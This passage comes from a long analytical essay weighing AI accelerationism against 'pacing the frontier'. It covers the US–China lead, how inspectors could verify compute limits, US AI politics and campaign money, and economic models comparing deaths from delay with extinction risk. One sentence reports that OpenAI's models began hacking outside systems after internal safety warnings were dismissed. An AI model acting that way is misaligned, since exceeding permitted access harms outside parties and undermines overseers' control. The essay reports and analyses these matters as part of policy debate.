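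Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that the United States would control it. Amodei would presumably reply that control depends on how carefully people build the system, so a careful democracy is safer than a careless dictatorship. That argument is coherent, but it works only if the United States has a long enough lead over China to take that care.

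### Is the lead long enough?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

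The project also modelled the waiting period, and estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days for each improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has also offered to do, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

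Whether the United States could afford such delays alone depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. Hyams thinks they rely on it heavily, because they learn so much from American models, and that they would probably slow down too. With a lead of three months, the United States would still be ahead by the following number of months, where a negative number means that China would be ahead:

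| American delay | China not slowed at all | China slowed half as much | China slowed 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 months | −2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 year | −9 | −3 | 0.6 |
| 3 years | −33 | −15 | −4.2 |

If unreleased models make the true lead six months, every figure rises by three months. The calculations are crude because copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. China would need its own chips and ideas to go further, so the negative figures understate the American position.

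Even so, the table suggests that Amodei and Lifland could both be right about what their own proposals need. The lead might be long enough for a waiting period of a few months, but a slowdown of several years would require an agreement or much tighter limits on Chinese computing. Their disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

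### What inspectors would have to check

Accelerationists reply that an authoritarian government would sign an agreement and then cheat. Their best example is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, but the treaty it broke had no system of inspections. The missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 included inspections, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. This history gives reason to distrust promises, but it also suggests that countries can rely much less on trust while inspections continue.

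Plan S, one of the plans that Lifland would like to negotiate, is a draft international agreement from November 2025. It would postpone superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, potentially for decades. Countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4, and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing models. The plan's proponents accept that it would sacrifice useful new abilities, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

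Simple arithmetic explains why the limit is as low as 16 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but perhaps only 40% of that in real training. Each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 160 | 220 kilowatts | 6 months |
| 1,600 | 2.2 megawatts | 18 days |
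| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, and satellites can spot its buildings and cooling equipment. A site with 1,600 chips could pass for an ordinary factory. Inspectors enforcing a limit as low as 10²⁴ therefore can't rely on satellites and have to account for the chips themselves.

Tracking advanced AI chips is easier than tracking most technologies, because very few factories can make them. New chips could carry a device that reports their location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require this for exports. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. If there were 10 million chips and the records missed 1% of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's production, which China may regard as a military secret.

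Inside a declared data centre, they would have to find out what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and inspectors would later repeat small parts of the declared work to see whether the fingerprints matched. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

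1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The method doesn't cover undeclared chips. It is also harder to apply to modern training, in which a model learns by producing huge numbers of answers, because this looks a lot like serving customers. Plan S sets a limit ten times lower for this later stage of training, but inspectors would still have to recognise when it was happening.

Research is the agreement's weakest point. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years, and the agreement's limit would no longer stop anyone from building it. Plan S therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Governments could question researchers and protect whistleblowers, but they can't count ideas the way they count chips, and a free country would have trouble policing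 what its scientists publish. The accelerationists' objection is strong here, because a closed society could hide a small team of researchers more easily than an open one.

Either side could also expel the inspectors and start again. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the other side would have only weeks to respond. An agreement that lasted for decades would probably have to require removing or disabling chips, not just monitoring them.

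A mild agreement may be harder to verify than a strict one. To check a ban on huge training runs, inspectors need to know where the chips are and roughly how they are being used. To check a 90-day waiting period, they need to know how each company uses its newest model internally, which requires the kind of access Amodei wants evaluators to have. Anthropic might give METR that access, but DeepSeek seems much less likely to give it to Americans, or OpenAI to the Chinese government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea of a verified slowdown across several countries an extremely complex form of arms control, and Anthropic acknowledges serious obstacles.

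The Cold War offers a more modest model. In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only training runs too big to hide, and leave out research and smaller runs. It would gain far less time than Lifland wants, and less each year as methods improved, but each country could check most of it from outside the other's borders.

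## Who in companies and government acts on accelerationist arguments?

Even a modest treaty with China would need the support of American officials, as would most domestic limits on AI. Verdon credits e/acc with holding back heavy regulation so far. This is hard to check, because officials who only want economic growth or a stronger army will often reach the same conclusions without having read any accelerationist writing. The best evidence of influence would be a decision that officials changed after accelerationists made their case. Without that, we can look at who advised the officials, who paid for the campaigns, and what the officials did when accelerationist principles conflicted with their other goals.

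### The national plan and the state laws

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, a goal Andreessen had named two years earlier. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, encouraging open-weight models, and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

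Andreessen's firm, a16z, had good access to the people responsible for the plan. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was advising the White House on AI, and the firm submitted its own proposals. It therefore probably had some influence, particularly on open models. But OpenAI asked for many of the same things, and Trump had already promised in his 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order on AI safety. The plan also contains measures that safety advocates wanted, such as testing advanced models for national security risks, research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Officials would have had no reason to include these measures if they considered catastrophic misuse a fantasy. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan.

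The influence is easier to see in the campaign against state AI laws. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), accelerationists want one light national standard because they think up to 50 sets of rules would be inefficient and would let Democratic states interfere too much. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill failed at the end of the year. On 11 December Trump instead signed an order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding.

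A president can't repeal a state law, and little more than a week later New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans. Still, the administration had persisted with a goal of a16z and OpenAI's investors after Congress rejected it, which is about as strong as evidence of political influence usually gets. The argument about 50 sets of rules supports a single standard but not a weak one, since a strict federal law would solve the same problem.

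### How national security led to control

In June 2026, however, the government took more control over AI releases. Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

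Accelerationists have warned since 2023 about licences that officials grant case by case, and this one is unusually opaque. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A small developer can't prepare to meet conditions it doesn't know, whereas a large one can at least call someone in Washington to ask about them.

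The officials' positions may have been consistent. If AI will decide the balance of power between countries, a government has reason to want its companies to build it quickly, and also to inspect each new model first and decide who else may use it. American nuclear policy also combined speed with government control. The Manhattan Project moved extremely fast, and in 1946 Congress put the technology under a government monopoly.

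A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows where this reasoning differs from the investors' version. According to Vox, the Defense Department ordered Anthropic to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused, and the administration blacklisted the company, which forbids other government contractors to do business with it. So the government wanted fewer restrictions on the technology but more control over the developer. An investor who thinks the state should leave companies alone can work happily with an official who wants the best weapons only as long as companies agree to the government's demands.

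Andreessen's own complaint hardly changed. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, and blamed regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure. When a16z posted this conversation, Anthropic's two models were still off the market.

### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a thread on X that had 173 million views within three weeks. Amodei called for pacing soon afterwards. News coverage of AI risk surged, and lawmakers began to ask for regulation.

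Trump responded on 14 September with a burst of posts. In one, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster", and the hoax he meant was the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Accelerationists argue that these companies want rules because rules keep out competitors. But Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has dismissed for years, so he may have reached his view of AI on his own.

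Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, that two days later an account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The White House shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Neither statement addresses whether AI is dangerous. Many people who worry about AI have no connection with effective altruism, and the size of the danger doesn't depend on whether they do.

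The second quotation comes from *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), the most detailed study of the campaign. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies, so he has a side in the dispute. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and picked out dozens of accounts promoting attacks on safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and targeting METR.

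Every line of attack became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to a16z, or to political groups such as Leading the Future, which a16z's founders and OpenAI's president largely fund. Others belonged to commentators with no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who think talk of AI danger is marketing.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome were prominent in the campaign, but much weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston searched for posts that fitted the story and then examined who had written them, so we can't use his sample to estimate what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. That would require a random sample of critical posts. The sudden rise could also have come from thousands of people reacting independently to the most widely read AI story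 of the month. One of his nine categories, the claim that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation, is a serious argument that people can hold without anyone paying them.

Many of the posts alleged in turn that warnings about AI are a bought campaign. Johnston grants that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize their message about AI risk. Effective altruism's biggest funder alone has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much safety work, also holds a stake in Anthropic that could earn him billions. He says he invests because he is terrified. Vox complains that accelerationists rarely acknowledge how well their principles suit their interests, but it discloses that a foundation behind some of its own AI coverage got most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic.

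### From "hoax" to accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined, promising internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that allows for these steps to be made law later.

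Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which weakens the case for letting companies regulate themselves.

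Accelerationists got the outcome they prefer, with no new law and no limit on the speed of AI development. They did not get it by convincing others that the risk is a hoax, since there would then be no need for an independent auditor. The meeting was held five weeks before an election to address Americans' fears about AI.

### What the election money bought

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The committee supports candidates of both parties who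 favour light AI regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws.

The committee is modelled on Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, spending it to punish a few opponents, and rewarding friends in both parties. If this works, most of the influence costs nothing, because legislators who have seen a colleague lose will avoid the subject.

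Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, as the main candidate it would make an example of. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Public First, a rival network that has Anthropic's backing and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them. It is unclear whether the money decided the race, since the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

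After that, both networks became cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending through late October went to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future did badly in the few it entered.

| Race | Candidate it backed | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
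| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in her primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |

The South Carolina figure covers two linked committees, and other trackers report $3.2 million or $4.1 million. Graham's opponent made an issue of the industry by calling her "Data Center Darline".

The committee's other wins were mostly in safe seats, and they should count for little, because any group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with the example of Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

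The losses need the same caution. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates that AI money supported were Republicans who might well have lost anyway. Most of the Republicans that Public First supported lost too. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups that shape AI politics, Gage (2026) warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. The guide also gives some support to the accelerationists' counter-charge, since committees on the industry's side spent $27.9 million on the campaigns, while those that wanted more safety or more public control spent $44.4 million.

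Voters' opinion of AI itself is less ambiguous. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an exit poll 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills or jobs, not extinction. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two days after the vote, in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer urged his party to write the September accord into law. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

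### Accelerationists who would slow down

Some people argue for slower development because they want AI to arrive sooner. On 22 September 2026, the writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The subtitle adapts a saying popular among soldiers, which means that people who rush make mistakes, and repairing them takes longer than being careful would have.

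The history of nuclear power suggests how this could apply to AI. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, yet American regulators didn't authorise construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason, because rising costs had already led companies to cancel many orders. Still, an accelerationist in the nuclear industry would gladly have accepted a few months of extra checks to avoid those decades without new approvals.

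Suppose that pacing delays AI by 2 months, and that a serious accident would lead frightened governments to halt it for 24 months. Pacing then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 2/24, or about 8 percentage points. This calculation counts only delay, not harm to the accident's victims, so even someone who cares only about speed could accept it. They could also reject it by arguing that governments would quickly forget an accident or that a temporary limit would never end. The ballot measures make the first argument harder to believe, because voters turned against data centres without any disaster.

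In November, accelerationists and safety researchers signed the same statement (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop a pledge to stop training stronger models if it could no longer understand and control them. Anthropic had blamed that decision on competition and the lack of regulation.

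Safety researchers can agree with that complaint because they object to the racing, while many accelerationists can agree because they object to the warnings, which they regard as an attempt at regulatory capture. An accelerationist's signature is therefore evidence that they distrust Anthropic, but they may not think AI is dangerous or want anyone to slow down.

### What a financial interest can tell us

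Nearly everyone with influence over American AI policy stands to gain or lose money by it, so rejecting arguments on that basis would rule out nearly all of them on both sides. Financial interests also don't predict opinions very well. OpenAI's Brockman helped pay for Leading the Future, while Altman, who runs the company, spoke in favour of pacing. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed pacing in July, though many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

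We learn less from people's word when they have a stake in being believed. Suppose you think a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an investor tells you it is safe. If investors would call a safe technology safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time, your confidence that it is safe should rise only from 50% to 54%. The investor's statement is very weak evidence of safety, but it gives you no reason to think the technology is dangerous.

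A statement is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it, but less so if many people could have made it and you hear only that someone did. Suppose each employee of an AI company has a 1% chance of resigning in public if its work is dangerous, and a 0.1% chance if it is safe. If one employee you picked in advance resigns, your estimate of the probability of danger should rise from 50% to 91%. But if the company has 3,000 employees who decide independently, at least one would resign about 95% of the time even if the work were safe, so learning that somebody resigned should raise your estimate only to about 51%. You would learn far more from the number of resignations, since you should expect about 30 if the work is dangerous and 3 if it is safe. Coxon's thread deserved attention for whatever reasons and evidence it contained, but its 173 million views did not make them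 stronger.

Some statements that seem to go against a company's interests do not. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company might write this because it sincerely feared the danger or because it was exaggerating the danger to sell its product. Any careful lawyer might also write it, because a company that discloses a risk is harder to sue over it later.

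Outsiders can check Andreessen's argument about regulatory capture or the record of the July attack, but they have little except a company's word that an unreleased model is safe or that its internal controls work. Because the company has so much at stake, there is good reason to ask for an auditor it can't fire.

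## Does speed win a cost-benefit comparison?

Audits and safety tests take time, and Andreessen argues that people die when AI is delayed. In a passage of his manifesto reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the "scores of common causes of death" that AI could fix. He therefore calls deaths caused by delay a form of murder.

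404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* replied that Andreessen was fighting a straw man, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do want something close to that. They have called for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, which would deprive medical researchers of some useful tools. Fortune also asked a better question, about the lives that AI could end. If people who delay AI are to blame for the deaths it would have prevented, then people who hurry it are to blame for the deaths it causes. Adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction means 83 million deaths in expectation, which is more than occur worldwide in a year. So calling delay "murder" doesn't settle the question, and we have to compare the expected deaths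 from delaying AI with those from hurrying it.

### The break-even point

About 60 million people die each year in a world of 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year costs 60 million lives, which is as many as we should expect to lose from an extinction risk of

60 million / 8.2 billion = 0.73%

A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points, its break-even risk reduction. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the figure falls to 0.18 points. Slightly newer data, with 170,000 deaths a day among 8.3 billion people, raise these figures to 0.75 and 0.19.

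A shorter delay breaks even with a smaller reduction in extinction risk. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's waiting periods to delay AI by two months. Even if AI would prevent every death, that delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.12 percentage points to break even.

Counting lives treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to that of a child. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years, all of which would be lost in an extinction. Most people who die in a given year are old, and curing whatever killed them might give them another 10 years. If AI prevented a quarter of deaths and each person saved gained 10 years, a one-year delay would break even if it reduced extinction risk by only 0.05 percentage points. If AI stopped ageing, people who died during the delay would lose centuries of life,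 but so would everyone else in an extinction, so the break-even figure goes back up to about 0.7 points.

At today's birth rate, about 13 billion people will be born in the next hundred years. If we count them among the victims of extinction, the figure falls again, to 0.29 points.

| What we count | What AI would do | Break-even for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now | Prevent every death | 0.75 points |
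| Lives of people alive now | Prevent a quarter of deaths | 0.19 points |
| Life-years of people alive now | Prevent a quarter of deaths, adding 10 years each | 0.05 points |
| Life-years of people alive now | End ageing | About 0.7 points |
| Lives, including those born in the next century | Prevent every death | 0.29 points |

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) takes the last idea to its limit. Every year that humanity stays on one planet wastes the light of countless stars, which could have supported an enormous number of lives. Reducing extinction risk still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

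The e/acc founders should find this argument especially hard to dismiss because they want intelligence to fill the universe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use it against accelerationists in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, arguing that humanity may lose a galaxy for each year it waits but would lose all of them if it went extinct. People who give no weight to lives that may never exist can reject the argument, and many do. But they only need to care about the next few generations, not distant galaxies, to get from 0.75 points to 0.29.

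### How much of the benefit would a delay postpone?

These figures rest on the assumption that slowing down AI for a year delays the saving of lives by a year. Medicine gives some reason to doubt this. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced, in "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3", the start of a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. People first took the drug in 2021, so by then it would have spent eight or nine years in human testing.

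Delaying AI can harm patients even when drug trials are slow. If every drug takes nine years to test, a drug discovered a year later reaches patients a year later. But if AI already suggests more promising drugs than hospitals can test, a year without better AI may do patients very little harm, because researchers can work through the backlog. A lack of research is also only part of the problem. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although doctors know how to prevent and cure it.

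Pacing the frontier also doesn't require anyone to stop using existing AI. Researchers could still use current models to look for drugs, and radiologists could still use them to read scans. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a quarter of deaths, and that existing systems, properly used, could prevent two-fifths of those. Delaying the next generation would then postpone only the remaining three-fifths of the benefit, and the break-even figure would fall from 0.19 to 0.11 points.

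Accelerationists reasonably answer that superintelligence would do much more than suggest drugs. It might predict which ones will fail, design faster trials and work out how ageing happens. This may be true, but safety advocates fear the same kind of system, and a person who expects AI to end ageing can't easily maintain that it will be too weak to be dangerous.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

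AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return. Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his first model, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as people run the AI, but in each year there is a chance δ that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has multiplied by exp(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is exp(−δT). Running the AI for longer is worth it as long as

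δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more of it. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at a 1% annual risk, people should run it until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, they should stop when v reaches 5. Americans have already passed that level, so they should never start.

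How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never exceed ū, however rich people become. At a 1% annual risk, the best choices are:

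| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the model. Two people who agree about the danger and about economic growth can still reach opposite conclusions if one values additional wealth more than the other does. Poor people, for whom extra income matters most, have more reason to accept the risk than rich people.

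### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at launch, and lets AI reduce ordinary mortality. If we set today's population and consumption to 1, the welfare of a society with growth rate g and death rate m is

U(g, m) = ū / (d + m) + [1 / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (d + m + (γ − 1)g)

where d is the rate at which people discount the future, minus the birth rate. Society should launch the AI if the risk is below

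1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

With γ = 2, ū is 7, and Jones sets d at 1%. Without AI, growth is 2% and 1% of people die each year, so welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to about 342, and the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350. But if AI also halves the death rate, welfare is 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

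| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra possessions do. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) explained that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have. In the model, only a person's total chance of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

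Andreessen's best argument is therefore about medicine, and his promises of near-zero prices and a material utopia add little to it. Jones also points out that the model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. This is the model's most questionable feature. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover.

In this model, discounting the future less can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, discounting less lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the limit from 30% to 91%. One reason for the increase is that the birth rate stays constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the number of births stays constant and AI doubles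 lifespans, Jones finds that a risk of up to 50% is worth accepting.

This seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste" because Jones's society has to choose between launching now and never launching. If it refuses, all future generations go without longer lives. If it could have the same benefits ten years later at half the risk, caring about the future would be a reason to wait. Jones acknowledges that delay might be best while the risk can still be lowered.

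His numbers can also tell us what a one-year delay would cost. We can work out welfare if the same AI arrives a year later, and then ask how much the risk would have to fall to make up for the loss. If the risk is small to begin with, the answers in percentage points are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A model built around economic growth gives break-even figures in the same range as counting deaths does. Both sets of figures are far smaller than the one-off risks in the previous table. Someone could accept a 25% risk if the alternative was never having AI, and still think it clearly worth waiting a year to reduce that risk to 23%.

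*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to cover pauses. According to a correction from August 2025, an error in the original code made it stop at choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not necessarily the best overall. In the corrected version, some pause is best in certain cases.

### Buying safety with money

A society could also try to reduce the risk by spending more on safety, without slowing AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares such spending with the response to Covid-19. The pandemic posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% to Americans, and they gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

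In the model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. With a 1% risk and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so it would be worth spending almost 2% of GDP.

Jones's main calculation assumes a 1% risk over ten years, at most half of which spending could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he varied the assumptions at random, the best level averaged above 8%, and in most cases at least 1% was justified even if people cared only about themselves. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, while effective altruism's largest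 funder has spent a little over $530 million on AI risk since 2016.

An accelerationist can accept nearly all of this, because it doesn't require anyone to build AI more slowly. But money can't always replace time. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but they can't study a model before it's built or learn in a week how it behaves over a year. And as Jones accepts, spending is wasteful if the risk is tiny or nobody knows how to reduce it.

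### Waiting to learn

Delay can be useful even if it doesn't make AI safer, because people may learn in the meantime how dangerous it is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many industries grow faster but may turn out to cause a disaster, and society learns about the danger over time. Jones summarises their result as showing that it can be best to delay adoption if the harm is hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting the technology slowly at first, then faster as a disaster comes to seem less likely. If the damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

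Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new system would kill everyone, and a year of testing has a chance q of revealing this in time. Waiting for the tests then lowers the risk of extinction by 2q percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, 0.75% of people would die during the delay who could have been saved, so waiting is better when q is above about 37%. If AI would prevent a quarter of deaths, waiting is better when q is above about 9%.

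The comparison depends heavily on whether mistakes can be reversed. If developers could always withdraw a bad system, they could learn by using it and wouldn't need to wait. Accelerationists are right that many faults appear only in use, and we may learn little in a year when nobody uses anything new. But this is a better argument for starting small than for rushing. A hospital can try out an AI system on one ward, which limits the harm from a mistake.

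### Choosing the launch date

Bostrom's 2003 paper favoured almost unlimited patience, but in 2026 he reached a very different result by considering only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die within decades anyway.

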